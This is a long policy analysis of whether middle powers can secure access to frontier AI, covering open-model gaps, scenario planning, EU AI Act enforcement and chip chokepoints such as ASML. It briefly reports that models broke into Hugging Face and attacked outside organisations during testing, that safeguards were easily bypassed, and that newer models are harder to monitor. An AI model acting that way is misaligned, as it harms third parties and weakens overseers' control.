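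Some of the advantage of closed models has little to do with their ability. In Mozilla's survey, developers got open models into working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to the tools for running them. Hardware also limits which open models a user can run. The best open model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that runs on a single chip scores 23 points below. A hospital with one small server would therefore lose more in a cutoff than the gap between the best open and closed models suggests.

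Benchmarks can also understate what open models have achieved. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that each benchmark suits a particular era, so using a single set to compare models over several years is misleading. They contrast DeepSeek's R1, which drew wide attention in January 2025 but was used for almost no paid work, with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agent tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

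### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on how large the frontier premium is and how fast the frontier is moving. Progress can be fast or slow and the premium large or small, which gives four scenarios.

In the "Chokepoint World" scenario, AI progresses quickly and the best models carry a large premium. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. More compute brings dramatic gains, the laboratories learn to block distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to restrict the best models, especially once they have military uses. Allied government agencies might get some access, but the public would get little. The United States would gain most, while the biggest losses would fall on countries that have nothing it needs. Carnegie advises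 countries to hold a place in the supply chain, or some other tie, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

Judging by their names, the other three scenarios cover the remaining combinations, and the two variables suggest who would gain and lose in each. "Transform or Die" seems to fit fast progress with a small premium. Everyone could get powerful models cheaply, so owning the best one would give little advantage. Countries that quickly reorganised their firms and public services would gain, while slow ones would lose business to competitors with the same tools. The sensible strategy would be to adopt AI widely, retrain workers and secure enough compute to run it.

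"Tiered Access" describes a case where progress is slow and the best models carry a large premium. Suppliers can sort customers into tiers and charge more for better access. Trusted allies do well, and everyone else pays more or waits. A middle power would want a long-term agreement that put it in the top tier, and would have time to negotiate one. It might also have time to build a competitive model, since the frontier would be advancing slowly.

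In the "Adopt for Advantage" scenario, where progress is slow and the premium is small, AI would resemble an ordinary industrial technology. Countries with strong companies and good data would gain by applying it well, and model developers would lose much of their power to set prices. A costly national frontier project would make little sense.

Governments must choose before they know which of these futures will happen. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend keeping options open, gathering information and guarding against the most dangerous outcomes. They consider leverage from supply-chain chokepoints useful in almost every scenario. They also warn against waiting for certainty and point out that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

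The two variables are not independent, as the Carnegie article acknowledges. If progress depends on huge amounts of compute, it may be fast and also favour the leading country. That makes Chokepoint World more likely than it would be if the variables were independent.

### Where "good enough" fails

For some users, a model's value depends only on how good it is, but for others it depends on how the model compares with a rival's. For the second group, an old model can lose nearly all its value while working exactly as before. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that competition between companies, and between attackers and defenders, creates a need for the best AI. Falling prices don't remove this need, because when today's best model becomes cheap next year, a rival may already be using its more expensive successor.

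The loss is clearest in cybersecurity, where a defender with a better model can find and fix a flaw before attackers know of it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, reports that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, attackers could get similar abilities from GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product, but its account agrees with AISI's on how quickly these abilities spread.

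Countries without early access still gain something from it, because when Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, its customers in Germany or Japan receive the repair too. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to attack Firefox before users had received the update. And no American company will look for flaws in software that a foreign bank or ministry wrote for itself.

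Weak defences abroad can also hurt the United States. According to Chatham House, malicious code disrupted hospitals across England in 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computer systems around the world. Washington therefore has some reason of its own to let foreign defenders use the best models, whether or not their countries have leverage.

In military planning, how good a model a country needs depends on how good its enemy's model is. Leicht, in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, thinks economic ties are enough to protect a country while AI remains mainly civilian, but expects security uses to create a need for models close to the frontier. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, writes that a supplier's home government could weaken an ally's forces by having the service withdrawn, slowing it down, or secretly replacing the model with an older one. A delay of a fifth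 of a second could ruin a strike, and the supplier could plausibly deny that it was deliberate.

Gupta gives no case of a government secretly degrading an AI model, but there is a precedent for refusing service. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate the Starlink satellite network in the area. An army can avoid such surprises by running an open-weight model on its own computers. For some operations, a slightly worse model that no one can switch off is the better choice, although it won't help much against an enemy whose planning is months ahead.

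In research, the first team to make a discovery usually gets the patent and the credit, so a laboratory with an older model could do excellent work and still lose both by coming second. How much a country loses by lagging depends on how AI develops. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the site Kritik Bakis, argues that even a narrow lead could be decisive if AI far outpaces humans and learns to improve itself. If progress is instead uneven and eventually runs into limits, putting AI to use matters more than spending whatever it takes to reach the frontier.

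### Where a lag of months is tolerable

Most work doesn't involve beating an opponent, and AI creates most of its value when people apply it. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their governments and economies. The research organisation Forethought adds that most of the other things needed to make AI productive are outside the United States, so most of the economic gains should arise outside it too.

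Neither argument supports using second-rate models, since Leicht and Ball want countries to adapt *frontier* AI and Forethought's forecast depends on continued access to it. Caffarra (2026) goes further in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, calling the alarm about losing access "a bit hysterical and unnecessary". Caffarra argues that open-weight models have significantly narrowed the gap, and that Europe's wealth lies in its industrial knowledge and data rather than in having the latest model.

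Slow adoption makes this reply more convincing. If a hospital needs a year to test a new system and train its staff, using a model three months older makes little difference to its patients. A model's benefits also don't disappear when someone else gets a better one. However, Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make existing tasks much cheaper. A country that relied only on open models would get the savings but would always be late to the new uses.

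### A bank and a manufacturer

Suppose a bank has lost access to frontier AI and defends itself with a model six months behind the one its attackers use. The attackers might work for a hostile state with its own advanced models, or they might be criminals who have stolen access to an American model. Ordinary criminals would more often use open-weight models, which the bank can also download.

Suppose a bank's payment software has 100 hidden flaws. The bank's older model finds 40, and the attackers' newer model finds the same 40 plus 20 more. Even if the bank repairs everything it finds, the attackers still have 20 ways in, and they need only one. Six months later the bank gets the newer model and repairs those 20, but by then the attackers have another model that finds still more. The bank remains exposed as long as its models lag behind the attackers', however hard its staff work. It can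 limit the damage by, for example, isolating important systems and installing updates quickly.

Suppose a manufacturer has costs of €100 million a year. The newest model would save it €6 million a year by improving maintenance and scheduling, and a six-month-old model would save it €5 million. Having to use the older model would therefore cost the firm €1 million a year, while using no AI would cost it €6 million, so its managers should worry more about adopting AI than about having the newest model.

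A lag hurts the manufacturer more if a competitor has the newest model and uses the extra €1 million to cut prices. If the manufacturer's profit is only €2 million, matching the cut would take half of it. Like the manufacturer, the bank can do much of its work with an older model, which can answer customers' questions perfectly well. How much lag is tolerable therefore varies within firms as well as between industries.

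A country may need guaranteed frontier access for only a small group of users, such as military planners, some research laboratories, and those who defend banks and power grids. That is a much smaller request than access for the whole economy, but the US government has the most reason to restrict models for these uses.

### What could change the gap

Limits on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could widen the gap between frontier models and those behind them. Leicht cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the frontier owe part of their success to this practice. He expects stricter identity checks and less open access, because American companies will struggle to recover their research costs if rivals can copy the results within six months. Withholding the best models from the public also prevents other developers from training on their answers.

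A ban on open-weight models could have a similar effect. Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban would not disable copies already downloaded, but they would become outdated. Chinese developers could also stop publishing their weights, which would leave middle powers with fewer good alternatives than the present gap suggests.

Scarce compute could also raise the premium. Serving one more customer with ordinary software costs almost nothing, but each request to a frontier model uses expensive chips. Leicht expects companies to ration access when chips are short. Open-weight models would only partly help because they also need chips to run.

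Developers behind the frontier can nevertheless do a lot with less compute. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, came within two points of OpenAI's five-month-older GPT-5 with roughly an eleventh of the estimated training compute. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the gap is large enough to suggest that better methods can make up for a lot of missing hardware. New American open-weight models such as Ergo also make the supply of open-weight models less dependent on China.

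Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because AISI's more recent cyber tests show that the gap has stayed roughly the same.

### The position in late 2026

For most businesses, late 2026 looks most like "Transform or Die", in which progress is fast but the premium for using the best models is modest. The best score on Raschka's index rose from 337 to 368 in about three months. Yet anyone with enough hardware can download a model that is three to seven months behind the public frontier and does much of the same work. A German manufacturer is therefore in more danger if it uses no AI than if it uses a downloadable model such as Kimi.

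Security work already has features of Chokepoint World. The most capable cyber models go to selected partners, and Washington has shown that it can exclude foreigners. The public indices may increasingly miss this part of the premium because they count only publicly available models. If Anthropic's pause on general releases lasts and other companies follow, open-weight models will appear to catch up even if the restricted models keep pulling ahead. A finance ministry that relied on the indices could then conclude that the gap was closing while the country's cyber defenders fell further behind.

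## Why might middle powers have no leverage over the supply?

The case that middle powers cannot influence the supply of frontier AI comes mainly from Leicht, with additions from the Europe 2031 authors and Forethought. It has four premises:

1. When compute is scarce, a supplier can easily replace a lost customer, so a buyer's threat to leave carries little weight.
2. Market rules do not bind a supplier that can do without the market, or that can get its own government to fight the rules.
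3. If a middle power applies pressure anyway, the United States can apply more, because its allies also rely on it for defence, intelligence and cloud services.
4. The American lead is growing, so whatever leverage middle powers have today will shrink.

If all four were true, middle powers would get only what Washington and the companies chose to give them.

### Buyers when chips are short

Every answer from a frontier model takes up chip capacity, unlike an additional software licence. When chips are short, serving a new customer in Hamburg uses capacity that a firm in Chicago would have paid for.

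Suppose a developer has enough chips to serve 100 firms, 80 American and 20 European, and earns €5 million from each. If no other firms are waiting for capacity, losing the European firms costs it €100 million. If 20 more American firms are waiting and would bring in €4 million each, the developer sells them the freed capacity and loses only €20 million. The loss Europe can threaten by refusing to buy is then four-fifths smaller, although Europe buys as much as before.

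In this example, the Europeans still get access when supply is scarce because they pay more than the Americans in the queue. Leicht doubts that they could keep doing so, because European businesses find it harder to turn AI into software revenue and governments are not used to million-dollar AI subscriptions. Washington could also put American buyers first, even if Europeans offered more. The GAIN Act, an American proposal, would have given Americans first refusal on American chips, and Leicht thinks the same idea may return for access to models.

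Developers would have a reason to resist a rule barring all foreign buyers. Forethought points out that a bigger market brings them more customers and higher prices. A developer that is short of chips can lose one country's customers without much harm, but losing all foreign buyers would remove much of the competition for its capacity.

In a May 2026 forecast, Leicht gave three causes of scarce access: security, compute and the US government. For security, developers withhold models that could help criminals and avoid foreign data centres where thieves might copy the weights. The government may have other motives. For example, an intelligence agency that secretly exploits a software flaw would want to know, before the public gets a new model, whether the model can find the flaw and so lead to its repair.

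Security concerns explain at least four of the five limits on new models between April and November 2026, and the US government was involved in at least two of them. The shortage of compute has had less dramatic effects. Leicht writes that developers have repeatedly reduced what they offer, and that Anthropic was so short of chips in the spring that it sought capacity from its rival xAI.

The supply of compute is growing quickly, but this may not last. Europe 2031 projects that world capacity will grow about tenfold from the start of 2026 to 300 gigawatts in 2030, but by only 24% in 2031. If demand were still doubling every year by then, the shortage would become severe. The slowdown is partly an assumption, because the forecasters estimated the 2031 figure with a curve that flattens by design.

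Prices would be a better test, since a shortage should make the same chips more expensive to rent. Leicht states that frontier capabilities have become more expensive month by month for years, but gives no price series. Falling prices for older models would not prove him wrong, because frontier capabilities could still be in short supply.

At least one leading developer was therefore short of compute in 2026, but a shortage bad enough to make whole countries dispensable is still a forecast. Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) describes a scenario in which this happens in 2029. Washington sorts countries into tiers, and most of Europe loses half its compute allocation from American cloud providers.

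### The AI Act as leverage

The EU's AI Act requires developers of powerful models to assess and reduce the risks they pose. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote Europe 2031, argues that the law relies on American providers fearing the loss of the European market. If compute becomes very scarce, those providers will have "very little incentive" to keep serving Europe, he told Science|Business (*Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, 2026).

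Leicht (2026), in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, also sees a political weakness. He considers the Act's code of practice for frontier developers effective on paper, but argues that a developer can quickly enlist the US administration to help it avoid a rule that becomes too burdensome. He therefore thought in January that serious enforcement was unrealistic.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. OpenAI had already disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had already reported that Claude attacked three organisations during testing.

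In September a Commission spokesman said that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October the Commission questioned both companies about the incidents. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

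The European Commission may next open a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings against both companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesman said it had so far "only sent requests for information". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the legal powers that would authorize each possible step.

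| Power | Article of the AI Act | Used against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | 91 | Yes |
| Evaluate a model, with access to it if necessary | 92 | No |
| Order changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | No |
| Fine the developer up to 3% of yearly sales | 101 | No |

A fine of three per cent of Anthropic's $65 billion annualised revenue would be about $2 billion, but the Commission would first have to show that the law covers what happened. The Act exempts research, and the models attacked outside organisations while the companies were testing them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts doubted in October that the Act reaches that far. If the experts are right, the Act does little to constrain how developers build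 and test their models.

The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Campaigners and researchers complain in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the strictest obligations rest on developers' own declarations. Companies must report serious incidents without undue delay, but the law does not clearly define "serious". In September, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on one incident that the Office already knew about (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

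None of this shows whether Washington would block real enforcement, because answering questions is only a small burden for a developer. The Commission has gone further than Leicht's January essay might have suggested, but it has not yet imposed anything that a company would ask the White House to stop. An order to withdraw a model, or a fine of $2 billion, would test whether Washington would intervene. The EU has already postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses of AI will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

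Even full enforcement of the Act would do little to improve Europeans' access to frontier AI. Its strongest sanction is removing a model from the European market, which would cut off European users as the American order did in June. The threat of removal could persuade a developer to make a model safer, but a developer with too few chips still could not serve more Europeans.

### American pressure outside AI

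A government that put pressure on Washington might face retaliation in another field. Leicht called this "horizontal escalation" in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded during the June cutoff. If middle powers tried to build their own frontier model, for example, the United States could impose tariffs on unrelated goods, stop sharing intelligence or weaken its support for European security, including in Ukraine. Leicht thinks a country would need to be stronger in general to protect itself against this, because no AI policy, however clever, could do so.

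Washington has tied technology cooperation to unrelated issues before. After Britain and the United States agreed a Technology Prosperity Deal, American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025. Cloud services are another weak point. The European Commission acknowledges, in a proposal quoted by Science|Business, that American companies' "sovereign" clouds do not rule out "degradation or disruption of the service".

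Hirschman's influence effect can also apply when a middle power withholds something from the United States. Suppose the middle power loses 1 by doing so and the United States loses 2. The United States then retaliates with a measure that makes the middle power lose another 6 but itself only another 1. The middle power would have to value its goal at more than 7 to continue, and it may never start if it expects the retaliation.

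Retaliation can also hurt the United States. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would lose a large market if Washington cut Europe off from American clouds, so few people would believe such a threat in a minor dispute. Tariff threats are easier to believe because the United States can raise tariffs in small steps and present them to voters as protection for American jobs.

Europe might also struggle to retaliate. In the Europe 2031 scenario, the EU tries to use its "trade bazooka", a law for countering economic coercion, but too few member states vote to use it.

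Middle powers can also benefit from linking AI to other issues. Forethought proposes that they support American foreign policy diplomatically and militarily, which would give the United States a reason to keep them strong. A country with little to offer in AI may have a military base or an army that the United States values.

No allied government threatened Washington in June, so those events do not show how far it would go in response. The premise is most convincing where a middle power wants to change American AI policy. Leicht sees "no way" that the US government would let another country dictate that policy. Washington has much less reason to retaliate against a request to buy the same models that American firms can buy.

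### Does leverage decline with time?

Forethought argues that middle powers will have less leverage the longer they wait, because the United States will pull further ahead in wealth and military power. Leicht explains how this lead could reinforce itself. American laboratories use their best models to develop better ones and spend the revenue on more chips, while limiting what outsiders can do with the same models. Fable 5, for example, comes with restrictions on its use for frontier AI research.

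Alternatives to American AI also become more expensive. Leicht guesses that a rival frontier project would have cost $500 billion if it had started in June 2026, and at least $100 billion more if it had started six months later.

The power to regulate from abroad may weaken too. Leicht argues that it works best when few politicians are paying attention. Companies had time to form habits and set up compliance departments under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, before serious opposition formed. Politicians now pay close attention to AI, and American officials watch anyone who regulates American technology companies.

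But some evidence points the other way. Europe 2031 itself forecasts that the American share of world compute will fall by 2031. American politics can also change faster than technology. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Leicht warned in January that even a Democratic administration would not welcome European regulation of American AI companies. That may well be true, but it would not rule out an agreement that the United States chose to join.

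A scarce asset can also become more valuable as AI advances. The more data centres American companies build, the more they need Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips, at least until they find substitutes. The influence that comes from being a large market or an early regulator is therefore likely to weaken over time, but the value of something the United States cannot make need not decline. Brookings thinks middle powers still have time to act, but warns that delay is dangerous because new industrial capacity takes so long to build.

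### Companies as allies

American AI companies often want things that their government does not, but the argument that middle powers have no leverage tends to treat the United States as one actor. In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026) argues that private firms have become powers in their own right and reached the negotiating table before the middle powers did. The June order showed the limits of their power, because the Commerce Department stopped one of the most valuable firms within hours. But the firms can still lobby, and Leicht expects a developer with large contracts abroad would ask Washington to exempt those countries from restrictions.

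AI companies' foreign business can also provoke Washington. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, cited a Wired report that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration accused of having ties to China. If so, Anthropic's wish to serve an ally helped cause the cutoff. Lobbying is likely to work better for ordinary commercial models than for models that officials regard as weapons.

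Competition between developers also gives buyers some protection. If one company left Europe, its rivals could serve its customers. In June, Europeans who lost Fable 5 could still use OpenAI's models or Anthropic's older ones. But competition would not help against an order covering every American developer, and it helps less when all of them are short of chips.

Forethought suggests that middle powers should use more frontier AI, so that the companies would lose more by cutting them off. But the middle powers would also lose more from a cutoff. Suppose a country would lose 3 from a cutoff and its supplier 1. If the country doubles its use, it might lose 6 and the supplier 2. The country's threat to leave would be no more believable, but the supplier would have twice as much reason to lobby against a ban.

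Some middle powers also have assets of their own. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals worth about $10 million, says they "hold real cards" in supply chains, capital, market power, diplomacy and talent. Some of these give much more leverage than others. A government can refuse an export licence, but it cannot easily stop its engineers from moving to California, and an offer to host negotiations is useful only if the great powers want to negotiate.

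### Which premises hold?

Leicht is fairly hopeful about commercial access. He argues that if Washington lets every American firm use a model, it cannot consider the model very dangerous, so it has little security reason to deny it to allies. He calls the Fable 5 cutoff a "red herring" because Americans lost the model too. That fairly describes how Fable 5 was withdrawn and restored, but Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations while foreign partners waited.

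| Premise | Access to models | Influence over development |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers are weak when compute is scarce | Partly holds: they lose bargaining power but can still pay | Holds: a threat to stop buying would change little |
| Market regulation does not bind | Holds: the AI Act can remove a model but cannot secure one | Unproven: the EU has not yet used its stronger powers |
| The United States can escalate further | Weak for commercial models, stronger for restricted ones | Holds |
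| Leverage shrinks with time | Uncertain: it depends on the asset | Probably holds for regulation, less clearly for scarce assets |

The argument that middle powers have no leverage is much stronger for influence over the pace of AI development than for access to models, since the companies and Washington would usually both resist pressure to slow down. A middle power that only wants to buy a commercial model has the companies' support and may need no leverage, as long as Washington has no strong reason to object. But this doesn't guarantee access, especially to the restricted models that cyber defenders and military planners need. To secure those, a country would need something that the United States cannot easily do without.

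## How much power does the chip supply chain give them?

Several middle powers make things that the American AI industry cannot yet do without. The Dutch company ASML uses German mirrors and lasers to build the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals, South Korean firms supply most of the memory, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's processors. Each is a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot soon replace. The Netherlands' dealings with Washington since 2019 suggest that the country has less leverage than ASML's market share implies, although Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that ASML gives Europe "great leverage".

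### Four chokepoints

A chip factory coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer, and the factory washes and etches it before starting the next layer. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres. The most advanced chips require its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light of 13.5 nanometres.

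The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's EUV machines, and only Nikon of Japan competes with it in DUV immersion. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan explains why EUV is hard to copy. To produce the light, a laser heats droplets of tin to 220,000°C some 50,000 times a second, and the light source alone has more than 450,000 components. Two German companies supply critical parts: Trumpf makes the laser, and Zeiss has a monopoly on the mirrors. Germany could therefore stop production of EUV machines as surely as the Netherlands could.

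China had a prototype EUV machine by December 2025, but it was not commercially viable, according to ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck*. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) cites assessments that China will not have a working machine before 2030. An American competitor could start from the light source, which an ASML subsidiary builds in California, but it would still have to match Zeiss's mirrors, which would probably take most of a decade.

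Japan supplies a wider range of products, but its position is less secure. *The two-sided chip-chokepoint war*, an anonymous online overview by pq-cybarg, credits Japanese firms with about 75% of high-end photoresist and more than half the supply of 14 critical materials, though these figures are only a rough guide. Japan's Tokyo Electron also makes etching and deposition tools, but the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research sell competing ones.

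Japan has used its control over chipmaking materials before, when it tightened export licensing in 2019 for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The factories kept running while South Korea found other suppliers and began making more of the chemicals itself. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A buyer can replace some Japanese materials within a few years, but the most advanced photoresists are harder to replace because a factory must test and adjust its whole process for a new one.

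South Korea's strength is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of it in 2025, and the American company Micron made nearly all the rest. Micron could expand, but a new memory factory takes several years to build and bring to full production.

Most estimates put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at about 90%. It also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into a single module. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, and TSMC is building more in the United States, but replacing TSMC's output in Taiwan would probably take at least five years.

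| Chokepoint | Approximate share | Time to replace | Governments able to restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 100% | Most of a decade | Netherlands; Germany, over mirrors and lasers; United States, over the light source |
| Japanese materials | 75% of high-end photoresist | One to several years | Japan |
| South Korean HBM | 80% | Two to four years | South Korea |
| Taiwanese fabrication and packaging | 90% of the most advanced processors | Five years or more | Taiwan |

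The replacement times are estimates for an effort with enough money and the right equipment. Each chokepoint has a separate estimate, although none of the four works alone. ASML sold more to South Korea than to any other country in early 2026, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, and TSMC needs Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software. Pham and Scholten compare the arrangement to a Roman *testudo*, in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

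### After a stop

If the Netherlands ended all EUV deliveries and servicing tomorrow, no AI model would stop working, because data centres and chip factories would keep using the hardware they had.

Maintenance would be the first problem. ASML's engineers work alongside its machines in customers' factories, and Dylan notes that they can learn some tasks, such as rewiring the light source's nozzle, only through experience. According to ASML, servicing and upgrades accounted for €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025. Factories hold spare parts and could take more from idle machines, so output would probably decline over months rather than days.

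A bill before the US Congress may soon provide a test by ending the servicing of ASML's machines in China. Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, gives an estimate of 343 DUV immersion machines in Chinese factories and warns that those factories could stop running. Critics of the bill think Chinese engineers would instead take the machines apart, modify them and copy them (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). EUV machines would be harder to keep running without ASML because they are far more complex.

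The lack of new machines would matter more later. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Suppose that new machines let chipmakers raise their output by 30% a year, and that each machine takes a year to reach full production. If output is 100 in the year of the stop, machines already delivered raise it to 130 the next year, where it stays. Without the stop, output would have reached 169 in the second year and 220 in the third, so the shortfall is 23% after two years and 41% after three.

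Even then, the world's stock of AI compute would keep growing, because the factories would still add 130 units of new chips every year. AI companies could also outbid phone makers for factory time, and better designs would get more computing from each wafer. Cutting off lithography would therefore threaten the models of two or three years from now.

Halting shipments of finished processors or HBM would have a faster effect. Within weeks or months, American companies would have too few chips to fill their new data centres. The effect of halting photoresist would come sooner than some and later than others, since factories hold stocks but the chemical spoils with age. But none of these governments could switch off a model that is already running, which Washington did in June.

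Investors would react well before those three years passed, however, because the share prices of American AI companies depend on expected growth. A believable threat to the 2029 chip supply could lower those prices immediately. Washington would also worry about falling behind China. Withholding lithography would work too slowly to be a good response to a sudden cutoff, but it could still matter in a longer negotiation about access.

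### American parts in Dutch machines

The United States helped create ASML's monopoly. In the 1990s Congress cut funding for EUV research, and the chipmaker Intel formed a consortium to continue it. Trade tensions ruled out Nikon and Canon, so ASML joined and licensed the technology. It then bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, and became the only lithography maker with access to the US patents.

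ASML still makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, another subsidiary in San Jose develops tools for finding defects, and ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. The chips inside the machines are largely designed by American companies or with American software.

The US Commerce Department has two ways to claim control over a machine assembled in the Netherlands. Under the "de minimis" rule, a foreign product falls under US export law if American parts make up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25%. Commerce can lower the threshold to zero for particular items, so a single controlled American part is enough. The foreign direct product rule depends on the technology used to make a product, so it can apply even if the product contains no American parts. A company that ignores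 either rule risks penalties and the loss of its American suppliers.

Washington can use either rule to forbid sales, but not to force ASML to deliver a machine. If the Netherlands withheld EUV machines from American firms, Washington could retaliate by cutting off the light sources, but that would end EUV production for everyone, including American firms. Dylan calls the likely result "mutually assured destruction at best". Washington has the advantage mainly because it can escalate elsewhere, in defence, finance or cloud services.

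The Dutch would also struggle to target the United States by halting ASML's exports. In 2025 only 12% of ASML's machines went there, while 25% went to South Korea and 22% to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. American data centres get most of their processors and memory from those two countries, so a halt would hurt TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung before it seriously hurt Microsoft or OpenAI. These chipmakers are some of ASML's best customers, and their governments are natural partners for any coalition of middle powers.

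Companies further down the chain also depend on their customers. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers, and the makers of HBM rely heavily on Nvidia. guywj argues in *The Limits of Leverage* that cutting off even one major market could erode ASML's technical lead, because ASML improves its machines by working closely with its leading customers.

Scarcity helps ASML, however. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company's planned capacity will not meet demand in either year. Like an AI developer that is short of chips, ASML can delay an American buyer's order and sell the machine to another waiting customer. It would lose little by making one buyer wait, but a general stop would cost it most of its business.

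### How Washington shaped Dutch export policy

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead and used them to make advanced chips, including Huawei's AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times. This method costs more and produces more defects.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment to China and asked its allies to do the same. President Biden raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal that month. In June the Netherlands introduced an export licence requirement for ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion models.

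The Dutch then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping to China until January 2024. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. American officials objected, and the Dutch government revoked some of the licences. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department had also claimed control over exports of less advanced ASML machines that contained any American parts. The Netherlands ended that direct American control and regained its authority in September 2024 by adopting matching rules, as Washington wanted.

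The Dutch seem to have had some influence. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, described the restrictions on American firms as a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would bear costs too. The Netherlands won time for ASML, and the October 2023 rule let the Dutch government tell Beijing that Washington had forced it to act.

But the former officials Dylan interviewed thought a Dutch threat had little influence. They said the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and that Washington would not have imposed the 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow China. None of the Americans named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back the foreign direct product rule, which one called a "pistol on the table". The main reason they gave was the Biden administration's commitment to alliances. Some also worried that allies would respond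 by designing American parts out of their machines.

Former officials may not want to admit that a small ally constrained them. Their account also concerns a Dutch attempt to keep selling to China. The Netherlands never threatened to withhold machines from the United States, so the account doesn't show whether such a threat would work. It does show that hosting ASML did not let the Dutch decide alone who could buy its machines. guywj goes further, arguing that ASML has led others to push the Netherlands around more.

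Washington's restraint has since weakened. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools for China. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls to their equipment (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would also affect Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

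The bill's sponsors have already removed some restrictions after allies and American technology companies objected, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. The version Reuters saw still restricted sales of DUV immersion machines to all of China. Because American companies also wanted changes, it is hard to tell how much the allies' objections achieved.

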